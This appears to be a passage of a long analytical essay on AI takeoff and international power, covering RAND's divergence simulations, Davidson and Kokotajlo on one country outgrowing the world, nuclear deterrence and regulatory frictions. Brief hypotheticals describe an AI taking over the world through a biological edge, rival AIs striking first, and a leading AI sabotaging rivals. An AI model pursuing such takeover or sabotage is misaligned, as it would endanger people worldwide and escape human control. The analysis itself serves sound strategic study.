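The lead closed in 20–24% of runs across all eight combinations, and a longer head start made little difference to this share. The head start mainly determined how wide the gap grew in the other runs. The gap reached 100-fold in 39–62% of all runs, depending on the combination.

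Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Only 82 runs reached it without a positive λx, 80 through the hardware moat and two through the development flywheel, because runs that began with the flywheel usually hit a hardware limit. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to RAND's summary. The fastest explosions took three years.

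RAND found that lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold would add only about one percentage point to the share of extreme outcomes. The difference is small because large gaps grow very fast in this model. If the logarithmic gap grows by 30% a year, a 50-fold gap becomes a 100-fold gap in less than seven months.

### What a follower could do

RAND then reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, but let the follower respond when the gap was still fivefold. One response, "full-stack denial," restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs to expand. The other, "ecosystem containment," uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

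| Response | Extreme outcomes averted, with an explosion | Extreme outcomes averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial has more effect without an explosion because the lead then depends on a chain from income to hardware to learning, and denial weakens several links at once. With an explosion, most of the growth comes from the technology itself. In runs where strong denial failed to avert a 100-fold gap, it still delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an explosion, but by only 1.3 years with one.

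However, RAND's "strong" denial lowers λx by only 0.06. That can make λx negative only if it started below 0.06, and RAND allowed values up to 0.50. The 11.5% therefore largely reflects how much denial RAND allowed, and is little evidence about whether a follower could stop an explosion by more drastic means. The 92.8% is also limited, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

RAND also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial averted about a quarter of extreme outcomes if it came early enough. It fits the other runs less well. In those, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, and even at a fivefold gap it did three times as well as weak denial. This is because feedback in the model doesn't get stronger as the gap widens, so a measure that makes a twofold lead shrink will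 eventually make a tenfold lead shrink too.

Delay could hurt the follower more than it does in the model, which leaves out any loss of influence. A country with a fifth of its rival's income might have trouble persuading chipmakers and allies to cut that rival off.

The results also fit poorly with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If strong denial averts nine in ten extreme outcomes that don't involve an explosion, then in most of those cases the follower could still have restored the balance, or at least avoided the worst. In many other runs, the lead widened but stayed below 100-fold, and the average income gap after 20 years was only 1.3-fold. RAND counts these runs as decisive because the gap is still growing, but a follower with about three-quarters of the leader's income is hardly locked out.

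### What the ranges build in

The shares depend on the range of values RAND sampled, so they are not probabilities. RAND drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs, and all of those runs diverge by construction.

We can partly correct for this by reweighting the runs. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepts the rest of RAND's ranges but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that λx is positive should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 24%. If they think the chance of a positive λx is one in ten, the figure is about 13%. The simulations can't help us choose between these beliefs about λx, and most of the disagreement about takeoff is over that choice.

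A positive λx is a demanding assumption. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past software progress find too little feedback for self-sustaining acceleration unless other feedback loops also operate. A positive λx also requires the leader's feedback to be faster than copying.

RAND based the top of the range on estimates of how much automated research would speed up software, which imply that the technology gap would widen by about 0.5 a year. But in the equation, λx is the rate at which the gap widens divided by the size of the gap, so the two are equal only when the leader is already about 2.7 times ahead. At a 5% lead, a λx of 0.5 widens the gap by just 0.024 a year. The model may therefore understate how quickly a small lead would grow at first and overstate how quickly a huge one would.

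Learning from deployment is also very strong in many runs. At the middle of the range for β, a leader with twice the follower's effective deployment improves its technology by an extra 41% a year, before any copying. RAND says it had no precedent for β or ρ and chose wide ranges to avoid ruling anything out. With these ranges, about 86% of runs with a negative λx would pass the flywheel test if hardware were ample, but only about four in ten diverged. The model therefore predicts convergence mostly because hardware is scarce, and far more of these runs would diverge if chips became plentiful for the leader.

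The head starts are also much larger than a 5% advantage in methods. Technology, deployment and hardware can each give the leader an advantage that grows by up to 1.0 a year in log terms, so after 24 months the leader could be about seven times ahead in each. Even at the average rate, a 24-month head start would put the leader about 2.7 times ahead in both technology and deployment, and so about seven times ahead in income, if nothing else widened or closed the gaps.

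A 5% lead in income would grow to 100-fold within 20 years only if the logarithmic gap grew by about 23% a year. The required rate is about 9.5% for a twofold lead and about 4.3% for a sevenfold lead. Small leads can become decisive in the model, but they require much stronger feedback than larger leads to do so in the same time.

### When catch-up depends on the gap

RAND assumes that copying closes the same proportion of the logarithmic gap each year, however far behind the follower is. If a wider gap made catching up easier, because the follower had more to copy and more reason to try, the lead would eventually stop growing. RAND accepts this and expects many of the runaway leads to become very large but finite in that case.

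The size at which the gap stops widening depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap grows. Suppose λx is 0.1 at parity and falls by 0.05 for each unit added to the technology gap. Leaving deployment aside, the gap stops widening at 2 units, or about 7.4-fold. If λx falls by only 0.02 per unit, the gap stops widening at 5 units, or about 148-fold. A follower might be able to tolerate a 7-fold gap, but a 148-fold gap could be as bad for it as an unlimited one.

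*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a finite gap more simply. In its model of two AI powers, the follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by copying. If the leader advances at a steady 5 units a month while the follower's own research adds 1 unit and copying closes a tenth of the gap, the gap settles at 40 units. At that distance, copying adds 4 units a month, so the follower also advances by 5.

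Unlike in RAND's runaway cases, the leader's pace here doesn't depend on the size of its lead. In Gan's illustrative calibration, copying also closes 10.6% of the gap each month, more than four times the fastest rate RAND considered. At that rate, the "stable gap" example would converge even with ample hardware. Gan's figure comes from fitting a scenario, not from measurements, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the copying rate, which RAND kept low.

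There is also evidence that catching up can get harder from far behind. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib 2003) compared two models. Followers always catch up in the first, but in the second a country with too little human capital can fall further behind. Data on countries from 1960 to 1995 supported the second model. A follower that has lost most of its research capacity may be unable to use what it copies, even when there is a lot to learn.

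Catch-up may also not speed up when the leader does. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* applies Kokotajlo's point about leaks and spying to whole countries. In RAND's model, λx would then rise during a fast takeoff and could turn from negative to positive, but RAND keeps it constant throughout each run.

### Trade and human labour

The two economies in RAND's model don't trade with each other, and no third country can help either one. If the leader sold AI services to the follower, both would become richer, and the income gap could grow more slowly than the technology gap. The follower might also have less reason to develop AI itself, which would leave it more dependent on the leader. It's unclear which effect would be larger.

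The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits output. RAND relaxes this assumption in Appendix B. While people still do much of the work, adding AI raises output by less, so a lead in deployment has a weaker effect on income and on everything that income pays for. As AI takes over more of the work, the results approach those of the main model.

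RAND finds no general rule that imperfect substitution makes a decisive advantage more or less likely. Imperfect substitution changes the timing and size of the gap, and its effect depends on how much AI each side already uses. RAND derived this mathematically without running new simulations, so we don't know how many of the 4,000 runs would have ended differently.

The appendix also considers only cases in which AI and people remain fairly good substitutes. If some essential work always needed people, as in Cowen's O-ring argument, the supply of people would limit how much an economy could gain from deploying more AI. A leader with a million times as many AI workers as its rival might produce only a little more. It could still gain from better technology, because technology in RAND's model also makes human labour more productive. But a lead in deployment alone could no longer widen the income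 gap without limit.

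## What turns a large economic lead into a decisive one

The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but little power to make it yield on anything it cares deeply about. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in an interview for 80,000 Hours. The gap is ten times as wide as the one RAND counted as an extreme outcome. So the size of a gap is not enough to support the argument's last premise, that a wide enough gap becomes decisive.

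### Dominating the world and damaging it

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires the ability to dominate the whole world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower standard, "major strategic advantage", which means enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A catastrophe here means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Anyone who controls a large nuclear arsenal already meets this standard without AI, but nobody meets Bostrom's.

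A small edge might be enough for the lower standard. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI wouldn't have to surpass people at everything. If attack is easier than defence, a relatively small edge in one crucial skill could be enough even to take over the world. Biological warfare is one example, because defenders have to stop every new plague.

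But an attacker who wants to rule afterwards also has to survive and rebuild. An AI that needs people to run its power stations would gain little by killing those people, and countries avoid engineered plagues partly because the disease could spread back to them. For a firm or a country, a small edge in one weapon is much more likely to lead to catastrophe than to domination.

Rivalry makes the danger worse. If two AI systems could each take over the world after preparing for long enough, each might strike early, even with only a slim chance of success, because waiting would give the other time to strike first.

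Whether a lead is decisive also depends on what its holder is willing to do. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires the holder to have both the ability and plausibly the political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A weapon that killed 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which could never use it.

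### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Davidson expects economic growth to accelerate once AI can do all mental and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, and that labour into more output. With this hyperbolic growth, a leader stays the same number of years ahead, but the ratio of its output to the follower's keeps rising. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, a country with a 50% larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times the size of the follower's. Davidson acknowledges that most economists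 don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder to turn a large economic lead into a decisive one. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead even if the largest country is outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring the total above half.

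Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly gain a decisive lead by itself. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is about 1 to 3. An eightfold increase would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same increase would give China two-thirds.

This comparison is quite loose. Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution. It ended at 8% of world output, and by then other countries were using many of the same methods. Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output. But the rounded shares he lists add up to only 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone stayed out.

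Going without foreign suppliers would be expensive. For example, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden split that cuts every country's output to a third. Recovery would take about 37 years at today's growth rate, 19 months if output doubled every year, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. A determined leader might accept the loss, separate from its partners gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

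In Davidson's example, however, everyone loses the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost half, the two sides would end up with equal output.

### Why copying is the hardest objection

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology spreads. Besides the usual ways of copying AI models, foreign engineers can buy a new chip or robot and take it apart. An announcement can also help them. When OpenAI presented its o1 reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing power, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

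A leader would also find it hard to keep production at home. If the United States led, AI would give it abundant mental labor, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies could earn a great deal by showing German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Each sale would profit the American seller but also spread knowledge of the technology throughout the German economy. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban these profitable sales, which would make the country poorer at first and might send the customers to China.

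Davidson sees two groups that might try anyway. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, which would let it block any trade it chose. More plausibly, the United States and its allies could extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The existing controls are a partial test of such an effort. After more than three years of them, CAISI still found leading Chinese models only six to eight months behind.

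The fear of setting a precedent seems a weaker obstacle. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

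### Resources that nobody owns

Davidson has a separate argument about unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined.

Suppose better technology has given a country 90% of world output. When it reaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth will stall and other countries will catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before then, it can keep its share permanently.

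A smaller lead would grow this way only if the first country to arrive could keep the others out. A country with 60% of world output that claimed 60% of the new resources would be no further ahead than before, and its rivals would have strong reason to resist if it tried to take more. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

### A small country six months ahead

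In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo went further, arguing that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion six months early, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. If progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, six months of progress would equal 50 years at the normal rate. Foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete.

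Davidson asked why copying should speed up less than inventing, since foreigners would have AI too and would start with more clues. They disagreed partly because Kokotajlo assumed that only the leading country had superintelligent AI, while Davidson expected Germany to buy or build something powerful as well. Davidson accepted that in the very fast takeoff Kokotajlo had in mind, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly, in which case the followers might be too slow.

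Davidson expects software progress to run out eventually, and other countries to then have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots take many more years to multiply, those countries will have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader will already have more than half of the world's productive capacity by then.

Whether a large economic lead becomes decisive depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Suppose a country starts with 0.5% of the world's productive capital and everyone else's stays constant. It would have to double its capital about every 24 days to own half the total within six months. A country that starts with 25% would have to double its capital only about every four months. Davidson estimates a doubling time of around a year just after AI can do all human work, though he expects stronger AI to shorten it.

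Similar arithmetic applies to a single company. If it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson first bet against this. After the discussion he found it more plausible, because the nine months should start only after the company has improved its AI much further. He would still bet against it.

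Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. ASML might refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months, and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader's AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff, or sabotage the follower to make waiting pointless. Davidson thought sabotage was probably the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side. But a country that sabotages its rivals is doing more than outgrowing them, and they may respond with force.

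Kokotajlo's own example also first gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, but he then realised that the United States would catch up quickly. The example works only if something else holds the United States back for six months.

### Nuclear weapons

In response to Davidson's essay, Winter-Levy objected that economic size matters much less against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate terms to Russia. Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with deterrence, but replied that an enormous economic lead would probably eventually produce the technology to disarm a nuclear rival. One reader added that a country with most of its industry in space would have little to fear from a nuclear attack.

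Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, discuss with Rodriguez how an attacker might disarm a rival. It could try to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles. None of these is useful unless it works almost perfectly. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and submarines are so hard to detect at sea that they sometimes collide with each other.

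Suppose a country has 300 weapons at separate sites, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.98% chance of success at each site, and it can't rehearse on the real targets.

Some strategists think an attacker doesn't have to prevent all nuclear retaliation, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, a partial advantage could make the leading country's threats more believable. Winter-Levy says most academics disagree, since even 10% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would be devastating.

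*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that a large AI lead could undo deterrence by the mid-2030s. It argues that AI could make intercepting a missile cheaper than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the attacker spends ten times as much instead. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites that look for the faint wakes of submarines.

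Pimpale's figures do not fully support this argument. In the accounts he uses, from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, mental work (research and administration) makes up roughly 50–70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reduce them tenfold, AI would also have to make production three to five times cheaper. That may be possible, since some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. Star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

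A fast takeoff matters because rivals need time to respond. They would notice thousands of new satellites, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at finding mobile launchers in existing spy photographs. They also have some cheap defences, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes more dangerous ones, including automatic launch systems and wider authority to order a strike.

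If deterrence survives, Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to win proxy wars but not to rule the world. For instance, if China led, the United States might no longer be able to oppose Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory. An economic lead could therefore bring large advantages without becoming decisive in Bostrom's sense.

### Coalitions and supply lines

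Weaker countries can also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 Elo points weaker than the rest of the world together, which would give them about a 15% chance of winning. But he also thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If he is right, a technological lead of about 30 years is enough to defeat a coalition of everyone else.

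The reader who objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel was arguing more broadly that Germany would have left its whole supply network behind. For instance, Tsarist Russia couldn't have supplied the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941. Kokotajlo eventually acknowledged that the reader might be right.

The objection applies well to AI, because a country with far better software may still depend on chip factories and machines it doesn't control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China about 15%. All other countries combined, including China, had about a third as much computing power as the United States, but some of them could have cut off the supply of new chips.

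Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's essay, suggests that these countries use their position before it weakens. They could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China unless the United States shares its best AI. They could also demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States stops sharing once it has superintelligence and no longer needs these countries. Forethought admits that such threats are far outside current political debate.

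Kokotajlo doubts that a coalition could share AI research as easily as it could impose an embargo, because research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. This argument was stronger in 2019 than it will be if AI does most of the research, because allies could then copy the AI system, provided they trusted one another enough to share it.

Technological superiority doesn't guarantee political control. The United States was far more advanced than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost both wars. They had no hope of conquering America, but they could make their own countries too difficult to hold.

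### How small the first edge could be

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a path from a small initial lead, through automated AI research, to economic, industrial and finally military dominance. By Davidson's arithmetic, a country whose economy is 5% larger than its rival's is only about 20 months ahead at today's growth rate. For that 20-month lead to become a 128-fold gap, output would have to double about every 12 weeks. For a country that starts 50% ahead, output would have to double only every two years.

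One of two nearly equal trading blocs could outgrow the other more easily than a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. A bloc with 51% of world output produces only 4% more than everyone else combined. If growth were hyperbolic and neither bloc copied the other, the larger bloc would reach 99% of world output after growing about 2,400-fold, while the smaller one grew 25-fold. Even modest copying could erase the 4% lead long before then.

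A small edge helps much less against nuclear weapons. If AI made interceptors 5% cheaper, each one in Pimpale's example would cost $9.5 million instead of $10 million, while a missile would still cost only $1 million. The leader needs a tenfold reduction just to match its rival's spending. It would first have to turn the 5% into a far larger advantage in AI, and then build the satellites and interceptors before its rivals could add enough missiles or sabotage its data centres.

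## How far slow-takeoff forecasts depend on frictions

A slow takeoff gives rivals more time to copy a leader or arm against it. But people use "slow takeoff" for forecasts that contradict one another. In 2018 Christiano used it to mean that AI would transform the economy before the most powerful systems exist. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. Cautious firms and regulators make Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast more likely and Christiano's less likely.

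### One name for several forecasts

In Christiano's forecast, AI that raises economic growth to perhaps 50% a year comes before AI that doubles output in a single year, probably by years rather than months. The forecast requires low deployment friction, because firms must adopt the weaker AI on a huge scale in the few years before something better replaces it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast requires high deployment friction, but it also rests on two claims about AI itself, as Second Thoughts explains. They think developers can improve AI in most fields only by learning from real use, so slow adoption slows invention too. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but Waymo's self-driving cars took some twenty years because the company had to test each stage on real roads. They also think people already perform close to the limit in many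 important tasks. For example, chance affects elections so much that even a vastly more intelligent forecaster might barely beat a good team of people.

Other forecasters expect a slow takeoff because of technical limits. Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes a version in which AI's improvement of AI accelerates only once machines can also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips. In that version, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

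METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extends current trends in computing power and algorithms, using deliberately conservative assumptions. In its median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Limits on computing power can therefore delay a takeoff by several years without making it gradual.

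Another technical limit is that some work has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that this could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. If each improvement depends on the result of the one before and takes a three-week training run to test, a laboratory can make only about 17 improvements a year, however many researchers it has.

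### Removing the frictions, then doubling them

Imagining the frictions gone, and then twice as strong, is one way to find out what each forecast depends on. Here "frictions" means rules, retraining and reluctance to change. A chip shortage is also a deployment friction, but the test holds it constant because it limits AI research as well as use.

If the frictions vanished, any firm could use a new AI system on the day of its release. Christiano's forecast would hold up well, since even mediocre AI would quickly raise economic output. Narayanan and Kapoor would lose their main reason to expect decades of delay, though they could still argue that technical limits will keep AI from getting far beyond human ability. Forecasts that rest on such limits would hardly change, although faster permits for power stations and data centres would ease the shortage of computing power a little.

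If the frictions doubled instead, a forecast based on technical limits would still have research continuing at much the same pace, but the public would feel the effects later. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would seem more likely to be right. Christiano's would be less likely to be right, because weaker AI might still not be approved for use when stronger AI arrived.

Delay alone doesn't make a takeoff fast. Suppose people produce 1 unit of output a year, and AI could produce a third of a unit this year, 1 unit next year and 3 the year after. If frictions always delay AI's output by two years, the economy follows the same curve two years late, and growth is just as gradual.

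The danger comes when AI gets good enough to bypass the frictions. Suppose this happens when AI could produce 3 units. With a two-year lag, AI is producing only a third of a unit, so total output jumps from 1.33 to 4. With a four-year lag, AI has barely affected the economy, producing about 0.04 units, and total output jumps almost fourfold. Both cases fail Christiano's test because no four-year doubling comes before the jump. Without frictions, the same AI would pass it.

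Christiano expected deployment lags to shrink gradually, from long lags for current AI to short ones for very powerful AI. This would avoid a sudden jump, but the economy would have to catch up while AI was still improving. If a two-year lag disappeared over four years, AI's actual output would grow about fivefold a year instead of threefold. The economy would have grown by only about a third before its first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would still count as fast.

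| Forecast | Without frictions | With doubled frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI transforms the economy first (Christiano) | Holds, with earlier economic effects | Fails if stronger AI arrives first or gets around the frictions |
| Gradual impact over decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Fails, unless AI stays close to human ability | Holds, unless AI gets around the frictions |
| Slow progress because of technical limits | Holds | Holds, with later economic effects |

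RAND's model behaves like the last row, in that slow adjustment of capital delays a widening gap without preventing it.

None of these forecasts determines who will be ahead, which also depends on how quickly rivals can copy.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on regulation

Yudkowsky made the case for a takeoff without economic warning in the 2021 exchange with Christiano. He thought the modern economy "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness" and rewards only inventions clever enough to get around bureaucracy. An online currency 10% better than e-gold would have failed because e-gold was already illegal, so someone had to invent Bitcoin, which regulators could not easily stop. In his view, regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and often forbids people to build houses at all.

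Yudkowsky said that a developer close to building a world-ending AI could probably also build a true self-driving car, but that regulators would not approve the car before the world ended. He therefore expected the world economy to grow at about 5% a year until almost the end, without a period of 30% growth first.

Regulation was only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He also expected AI to cross a threshold, as a nuclear pile does when its reaction becomes self-sustaining. He needs this threshold to explain a sudden jump, because regulation alone would only delay the growth curve. For growth to jump, AI must become able to ignore the regulators or do without the economy they regulate.

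Christiano answered that there was plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He thought some places might refuse to build these things, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He also argued that AI could have a large economic effect without most people adopting it. Google already made up about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10–20%.

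He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Friction inside AI companies would threaten his forecast more than friction outside them, because abilities could build up unused and then take effect all at once. There is little sign of this refusal in 2026, when Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

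In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allows robotic factories. Restaurants, hotels and grocery shops are worth about another trillion, and AI could take orders and track stock there without breaking any rules. Software development is almost unregulated. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could carry out a machine's advice. Shulman thought such uses could more than double output, even if the sectors AI couldn't improve held the economy back.

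Yudkowsky objected that this list of reasons for optimism didn't specify how much to allow for things going wrong. He pointed out that in 2020 a similar optimist would have predicted that some country would build vaccine factories long before American regulators approved the vaccines. Shulman replied that past growth figures already reflect the usual amount of foolishness, and that medicines are among the most heavily regulated products. Even so, he had correctly bet that regulators would approve the pandemic vaccines unusually fast.

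The reply about growth figures is good because electricity and computers raised output despite plenty of bad policy. But Shulman's list shows only that many uses of AI are legal, not that firms will adopt them quickly. The Indian textile firms left legal, profitable methods unused for years. Shulman also admitted that the weaknesses that keep AI from taking over AI research will limit it in other sectors too. So by the time AI can double the economy, it may be close to improving itself without help. He expected roughly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, with AI producing a lot of economic value beforehand.

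Readers of Dourado's essay on housing, energy and medicine made a similar argument. One pointed out that the obstacles he described only count against a slow takeoff that has large economic effects. Another concluded that AI was just as likely to become dangerous, but now less likely to disrupt the economy first. It could grow more capable inside a laboratory while regulation kept everyone else from noticing.

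Frictions may weaken as the stakes rise. Countries put up with bad planning rules when growth is 2 or 3% a year. If AI allowed one country to grow by 20 or 30%, others would see that they were falling behind and might change their rules. This seems plausible over a decade, but much less so if the takeoff lasts only a year or two, because governments would first have to see the growth and then agree on its cause.

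A boom could also start in a single industry. One commenter on Dourado's essay estimated that even if productivity stagnated in every sector he discussed, the semiconductor industry alone could become the main source of faster growth. This would happen around 2040 if the industry grew 30% a year, or around 2030 if it doubled every year.

### Progress inside a data centre

AI developers can avoid most outside friction by using their best systems to improve AI in their own data centres. In the classic view of fast takeoff, as Cotra describes it, AI software improves rapidly while physical technology barely changes. The resulting AI then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. A six-month lead in AI could then become a lead of centuries in weapons.

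*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep getting better at its developer's tests, and might look superintelligent, but much of that progress would disappear in the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed's main reason is that AI gets good at what it can practise, and developers lack the data to let it practise most things. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to run a company, but very few complete records of the decisions involved. Training an AI on such writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because programmers leave behind their code. Even if AI learned far more from each example than it does now, Reed says, it would make no progress where there were no examples.

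Simulations have a similar problem, since someone has to know whether success in the simulation means success outside it. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. If the gap is that large in programming, it may be larger in politics or warfare. Reed also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act, such as how millions of customers will respond to a new product.

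He admits that parts of this are guesswork, and the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano contains a strong objection to it. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains later designed nuclear reactors, so general ability can clearly reach far beyond the problems that produced it. But Fermi's team also needed uranium and graphite. A brilliant AI in a data centre might learn physics or business much faster than any person once it had access to the world, and still have to wait for experiments and customers.

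Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could develop such a fast learner, because its researchers would need varied, realistic problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. This is probably too pessimistic, since developers could leave some subjects out of an AI's training and then measure how quickly it learns them, though the test would still use existing data.

Reed's argument is also much weaker for AI research than for most other work. Every training run produces new data about training, and the developer can see the result without asking a customer. So even if he is right, AI could rapidly improve at AI research, programming and perhaps hacking, while remaining far less capable of running factories or fighting wars. Small gains could compound in the laboratory, but the resulting lead would be harder to turn into a decisive advantage.

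If developers need data from real use, one with slightly better methods may also lose to one with better access to customers. Reed expects companies and governments that hold records of real work to gain bargaining power, and cites Ukraine as a government already using that power. AI developers might respond by entering one industry after another to get the data they need. The most valuable small advantage might then be a contract with a hospital chain or an army rather than a cheaper way to train a model.

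The effect of friction on a takeoff depends on Reed's question of whether AI needs contact with the economy to gain broad ability. If it does, regulation and reluctant customers slow AI itself, and doubling these frictions makes the takeoff more gradual. If it doesn't, AI still progresses at full speed while the frictions hide its effects, so doubling them makes the eventual jump larger. People who count on slow institutions to keep a takeoff gradual are therefore relying on something like Reed's argument.

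### AI revenue as a test

Growth in world output may come too late to settle the argument, so Christiano later proposed watching AI revenue. The slow view predicts that AI companies should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He suggested that on the fast view, explosive growth could start when revenue was anywhere from $10 million, the work of a ten-person team, to $10 trillion.

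That range spans six tenfold increases in revenue. If someone who believes in a fast takeoff thinks the explosion is equally likely to begin during each one, every increase that passes without an explosion rules out a sixth of the original possibilities. When Christiano wrote, he expected revenue from large general AI systems to be around $1 billion in 2023. Two of the six increases had already passed without an explosion, which multiplied the odds of the slow view relative to the fast one by 1.5.

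OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since grown from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI. On Christiano's scale, revenue has now passed about 72% of the fast view's range, which favours the slow view by about 3.5 to 1. Someone who began at even odds should now give the slow view a 78% chance.

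But one reader who expected a fast takeoff objected that nobody had made the prediction Christiano was testing. A theory about very powerful AI need not predict how much money weaker AI will make, just as the law of conservation of energy need not predict the half-life of tritium. Translation alone was already a $60 billion industry, and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, so everyone should have expected at least a billion dollars of revenue.

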